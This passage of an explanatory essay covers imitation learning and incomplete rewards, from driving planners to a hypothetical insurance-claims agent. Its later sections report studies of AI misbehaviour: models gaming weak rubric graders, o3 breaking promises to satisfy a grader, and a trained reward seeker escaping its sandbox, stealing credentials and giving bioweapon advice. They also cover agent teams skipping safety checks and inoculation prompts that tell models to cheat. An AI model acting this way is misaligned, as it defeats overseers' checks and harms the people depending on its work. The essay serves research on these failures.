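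The older problems persist. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that developers still commonly train and test planners against driving logs, and that accurate prediction does not ensure reliable driving. It tries to correct three failures, including stalling, which Codevilla and colleagues described in 2019.

### Copying someone who knows more

*LEAD* addresses a different problem, which arises when the recorded driver has information that the learner lacks. In simulators, the demonstrator is often a program that knows the position of every vehicle, including those the learner's cameras can't see. If it brakes for a hidden car, the learner sees it brake for no apparent reason. *LEAD* therefore restricted the information the demonstrator could use, so that the learner could follow its decisions.

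*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a better-informed expert can mislead a model. In its example, one box contains a prize and the other contains a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert's choices learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

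When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, so its real chance of finding the prize is one half. But it predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own guess like the choices of someone who knew where the prize was, and those boxes always contained it.

A longer example uses five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it happens to play machine 3. If it treats this as an expert's choice, its confidence in machine 3 rises to

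0.6 / (0.6 + 4 × 0.1) = 60%

If machine 3 then pays nothing, the model's confidence in it falls only to 33%, which is still higher than the 20% it had before playing. A model that learned only from the result would have dropped from 20% to about 8%. In three sample runs of 20 plays, the model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine twice, while the corrected version found the best machine every time.

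More recordings don't remove this error, because in all of them the person choosing had information the model lacks. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions." Their solution resembles DAgger, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. An archive alone generally can't provide this, because it doesn't show what would have happened after the model departed from the recorded choice.

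*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* connects the two problems by treating the hazard as the hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. The error is small when the model can observe enough to infer what the expert knew. In driving, the hazard is often in view, but a doctor's impression that a patient looks ill is harder to recover from a chart.

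### What carries over to office work

Errors can compound in an office too, since an agent that opens the wrong file at step 5 may spend the next 80 steps working from it. But many office mistakes are easier to undo than a collision, and an agent can usually stop and ask, which a car in fast traffic can't. DAgger's guarantee is therefore most useful for work such as drafting a spreadsheet, where somebody can easily correct a slip, and weakest for actions like sending a payment.

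Office records also contain the equivalent of brake lights. Suppose the claims software displays "payment in progress" as soon as a handler starts approving a payment. A model trained on screenshots could learn to approve payments when that message appears. It could also learn to leave waiting claims alone, because a claim nobody has touched this morning will usually still be untouched an hour later. Current language models have learned much more about offices than the early driving models had learned about roads, so they should make fewer obvious mistakes of this kind, but they are less likely to have learned what a particular company's status messages mean.

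Ortega and colleagues' argument may matter more in offices than on roads, because office records omit more of what people knew. They point out that language models can treat their own earlier words as evidence, but they did not test office agents. In the claims office, handlers paid at once only after the surveyor had reassured them by telephone. A model that copies them might approve a payment, find its own approval in the file, and then tell the claimant in writing that the surveyor has confirmed the damage. Reinforcement learning could correct this only if the grader checks whether anyone spoke to the surveyor.

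The penalties and invented mishaps are harder to transfer to insurance claims. Software can calculate from positions alone whether two cars have collided, but it can't tell from one claim file whether another insurer has already paid for the same floor. Bansal and colleagues could move a recorded car half a metre and calculate a reasonable way back. If a developer changes a recorded claim so that the surveyor hesitates on the telephone, the developer has to ask the handler what they would have done, because it can't be calculated.

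## What models learn when the reward leaves something out

Lu and colleagues left lanes out of the reward they wrote for their driving model, and the trained model sometimes strayed from its lane. An omission like this can do a little harm, or it can do enough to outweigh all the benefit of training on the reward. Economists and AI researchers have worked out some of the conditions that determine how much harm it does.

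### When an incomplete reward does harm

Suppose the staff of a claims office have ten hours a day for two kinds of work. They process files, which the log records, and they check things with surveyors and colleagues, which it doesn't. If they spend x hours on files and y hours on checking, the value of the day's work is

√x + √y, where x + y is at most 10

The square roots make each extra hour of one kind worth less than the last. The office currently spends three hours on each kind and has four hours to spare. A developer then trains a model to run the office and rewards it only for x.

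| Stage | x | y | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| The spare hours go to files | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Checking starts to shrink | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| The reward reaches its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The reward works at first because the model has spare hours and can raise x without cutting back on checking. Once those hours run out, it can raise x only by cutting y, and the work ends up worth less than before training. The work would be worth the most, 4.47, with five hours each of x and y, but the reward is higher for seven hours of x and three of y.

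*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this problem. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the machine's reward depends on only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This need not be disastrous. But if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete reward eventually reduces the outcome's value to the person to any given level, however low. In the paper's example of a content feed with four valued attributes, this loss occurred whichever two the reward included.

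The theorem doesn't imply that every incomplete reward is harmful. In the claims office, checking can't fall below zero hours, which limits the loss. If a rule guaranteed 0.2 hours of checking a day, the final value would be 3.58, slightly better than at the start. An office that began with one hour of each would gain even from full optimisation. The theorem also assumes that the machine fully maximises the reward, which rarely happens in training, and that the omitted work competes with the rewarded work for a scarce resource.

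Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing the omitted attributes. Holding checking at three hours would give the office a value of 4.38, close to the best possible, but the developer would have to know what to protect. The other is to revise the reward regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Revision works in the model because the person can observe the whole state of the world, including the attributes missing from the reward, but a manager who relies on the log would not notice that checking had stopped.

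Economists had studied the same problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. They argued that a bonus for measured tasks draws effort away from unmeasured ones, so an employer who needs both may do better with a small bonus or none. By similar reasoning, they argued that it can help to assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people.

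A fixed wage works because most people do some of the unmeasured work anyway. Reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent, since a model that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing from it. The closest option is to train less on the incomplete reward and rely more on what the model already does. A developer could also follow the advice on job design by training hardest on tasks whose records are nearly complete.

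*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that gaps in rewards are as unavoidable as gaps in contracts. Parties often leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect a court to fill the gaps later, when it has better information. A model in training has no court, so whatever the reward leaves out has to come from somewhere else, such as what the model learned before.

### What models exploited in rubrics

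The theorem assumes that the reward measures the included attributes correctly, but graders make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, 19,800 scientific ones. Each question had its own rubric, which a grader model applied. In each field, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the answers against the same rubrics, without affecting the training.

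Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the grader's new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the grader had just begun to credit criteria with a total weight of 10, and all three members rejected the credits for criteria weighing 4, the rate would be 40%.

| Field | Weak grader, start to end of training | Strong grader, range during training |
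|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of training, the panel judged most of the new reward the model earned from the weak grader to be undeserved. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 even as the weak grader's reward kept rising. When trained with the strong grader, the model finished at 0.316. The problem wasn't limited to a small model, since two larger ones, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also exploited the weak grader in medicine at a similarly rising rate.

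Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36%, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer left unstated or unsupported. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. In the insurance office, a criterion might require the model to confirm the damage with the surveyor and to rule out a claim on another policy. A grader that accepts partial answers would give full credit for confirming the damage alone, so the model would have no reason to ask about the other policy.

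To test graders, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever a criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. When grading the edited answers, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 70%. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the grader gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. A model trained with a grader like this can earn the reward without asking the question.

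Their remedy marks an answer three times on each criterion, for whether it meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and then uses the lowest mark. It also rewords vague criteria during training. The remedy raised accuracy on a medical question set by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with training on an ordinary grader. But the rewording has to preserve the rubric's requirements, so it can't add a requirement that the rubric's author never thought of.

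Better grading doesn't solve that problem either. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the three panel models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. The table shows the average marks they gave without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

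| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% on avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

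This evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting, with AI models as the judges. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall mark fell by 0.24. Still, the explanation is plausible, especially for rubrics drawn from work records. A finished memo shows what its writer put in, but not the mistakes the writer avoided. The insurance expert who adds duplicate payments to a rubric as a pitfall does so from memory, because they don't appear in correctly handled files. METR's maintainers likewise rejected code for faults that no test covered. Adding more criteria about what to avoid is the obvious next step, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

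They do offer a way to tell when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer calculates how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak grader's reward didn't show when to stop. The measure helps when the grader is bad, but it can't detect a gap in the rubric because it only tracks how well the model has absorbed that rubric.

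### Learned rewards that follow the wrong cue

A developer can train a model to predict which of two attempts people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward, instead of writing a rubric. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts according to the true reward, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained robots on the learned reward.

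| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all of the recorded attempts moved the spoon toward the mouth from the front, so moving closer to the mouth and moving toward the back of the head looked the same in the data. The learned reward favoured moving toward the back of the head, and the robot took the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. It scored much higher on the learned reward than a robot that fed people properly. Accuracy on held-out records did not reveal the problem, because those records contained nothing like the robot's behaviour.

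In another test, the reward model had no information about the food. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even with the same information missing from its own inputs, so the gap in the reward caused the drop. Similarly, a developer might give a claims model a telephone and train it on a reward learned from files that omit telephone calls. That reward could predict past outcomes very well and still give the model no incentive to call anyone.

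These were small neural networks whose only information about feeding people came from the data, so their success rates are weak evidence about current language models. The two remedies are more likely to apply to language models, though both require someone who knows which cues matter. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in the reaching task, and adding a direct signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch helped in the scratching task.

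### One reward, several goals

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something the developer didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the developer gives the model a poor proxy for the intended goal.

The standard example is the video game CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before, but ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels made this less common. *Goal Misgeneralization*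 (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. A little variety in training can therefore be enough, if it separates the intended goal from the one the agent might learn instead. An insurer could add some duplicate claims to an archive of honest ones, but someone would first have to know that duplicates were the problem.

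*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to office work, in which a model is trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Although every label is right, the training doesn't determine whether the model learns to predict which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct. These predictions differ when a program would fool the engineer.

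At least four goals could give the claims model a perfect score on the archive. Suppose the grader checks for a report request, a plausible payment and a civil letter. The model then receives a duplicate claim that nobody will review, and it can phone the surveyor.

| Goal | What the model would do with the duplicate claim |
|---|---|
| Do the job | Ring the surveyor, find out about the other policy and refuse to pay twice |
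| Reproduce what the records show | Request a report and pay about 20 minutes later without ringing, since no call appears in the records |
| Satisfy the grader | Hard to predict, because there is no grader to satisfy |
| Look competent | Write a confident letter and a tidy file for whoever might read them, and probably pay |

Models with these goals also respond to different changes. A model whose goal is to do the job will act differently when the facts of the claim change. One that reproduces records will be mostly unaffected by facts missing from the records or by the chance of a review. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will act differently when its beliefs about the grader change, and one whose goal is to look competent will act differently for different readers. Real models may well have a mixture of these goals.

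In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test for the third goal. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often when the leadership preferred completion.

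The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long reinforcement learning run. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The rates for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Across 14 other coding tests, the model also followed the grader more often as the run went on. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what its grader rewards, but these versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

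There is less direct evidence about whether models learn to want to look competent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them without becoming more accurate. This result fits the goal of satisfying the grader equally well, because the systems were persuading their own graders.

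### When rewarded cheating spreads

When a model can earn reward by cheating, the effects may reach well beyond the task. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in its production training. Højmark and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that training on overt reward hacking increased misconduct in unrelated situations, because the models came to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

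Developers can reduce the spread with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions instead of learning to disobey them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such prompts. One is a request to cheat whenever possible, because this helps the developers find weaknesses in their tasks. Another describes passing the grading script as the only goal and the task description as merely a guide. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting a partial solution that can still have unwanted effects.

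A similar prompt might help with incomplete records. The developer could tell the model that the grader checks only the file, and that a handler would normally ring the surveyor too. That might make the model less likely to learn that the call doesn't matter. None of these researchers tried this with omitted work, and the developer would first have to know that handlers make the call.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) followed up Anthropic's study on a larger scale by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production training environments where they knew a model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised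 attack.

But when there was no clear grader, and no misconduct that would earn a high reward, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This suggests that in the unpredictable row of the table, a model with no grader to satisfy falls back on what it learned elsewhere. That is only partly reassuring, because ordinary alignment tests barely detected the problem and real offices have many things that resemble graders, such as customer ratings, audits and monthly targets.

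These environments were chosen because they rewarded cheating. Failing to score a telephone call is a much milder fault in a grader, and a model that skips the call has broken no rule it was given. None of these studies shows that training with innocent omissions in the grader leads to theft or sabotage.

### Teams of agents and unassigned work

Much of the work missing from records is coordination that nobody was assigned, like the colleague's warning about duplicate claims. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents do this kind of work for each other. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets. The paper compared a single agent with a team of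 nine running on the same model, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders.

The teams usually built less safe programs than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models.

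In the transcripts, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

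Letting agents chat as a group and review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

The evidence was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The evidence is also limited to five models, all from Anthropic.

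Srinivasan and colleagues show that a model can have a norm and still not act on it. The same model that checked for missed patients when it worked alone often left the checking to others in a team. The researchers do not trace this problem to the rewards used in training. Rewarding each agent for its own finished piece could produce it, but so could training agents to follow instructions closely. They also point out that agents that exceed their assignments can cause harm too.

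### Whether other training fills the gaps

Capable models may well supply much of what a reward omits, because they have read a great deal about insurance fraud, bed sores and broken promises, and developers also train them on written principles. If a reward simply leaves out a norm, training doesn't directly discourage the model from following it. The behaviour of Qi and colleagues' model without a grader and the greater care that single agents took in the sepsis task both fit this view. However, Mythos Preview's large gap in that task is evidence against relying on capability alone.

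In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when a reward works against such norms. They taught an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems.

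Halfway through this training, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the two rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. In a second experiment, on coding tasks that allowed cheating, the models with the constitution still learned to cheat. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made little difference.

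The models with the constitution also justified their harmful answers more often. The reasoning before 92% of these answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. A claims model might similarly justify not ringing the surveyor on the grounds that it has already requested a report.

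Some of the norms did survive. After learning to answer harmful requests, the models with the constitution lied barely more than before on an honesty test. After learning to cheat in multi-step coding tasks, they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks. Khursheed and colleagues also cite other work in which later training barely weakened some norms but erased others. Their own model is small by current standards, and a larger one might follow its principles more closely or be better at rationalizing violations.

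Their experiments rewarded the model for breaking a rule, whereas an incomplete reward often just leaves one out. But an incomplete reward also favors breaking the rule when following it lowers the score on something the reward does measure. Ringing the surveyor takes time, so a bonus for speed penalizes the call, even if the developer never thought about phone calls. A penalty for long conversations discourages questions in the same way. The model is much more likely to keep the habit of checking if the reward doesn't depend on time and leaves room for questions.
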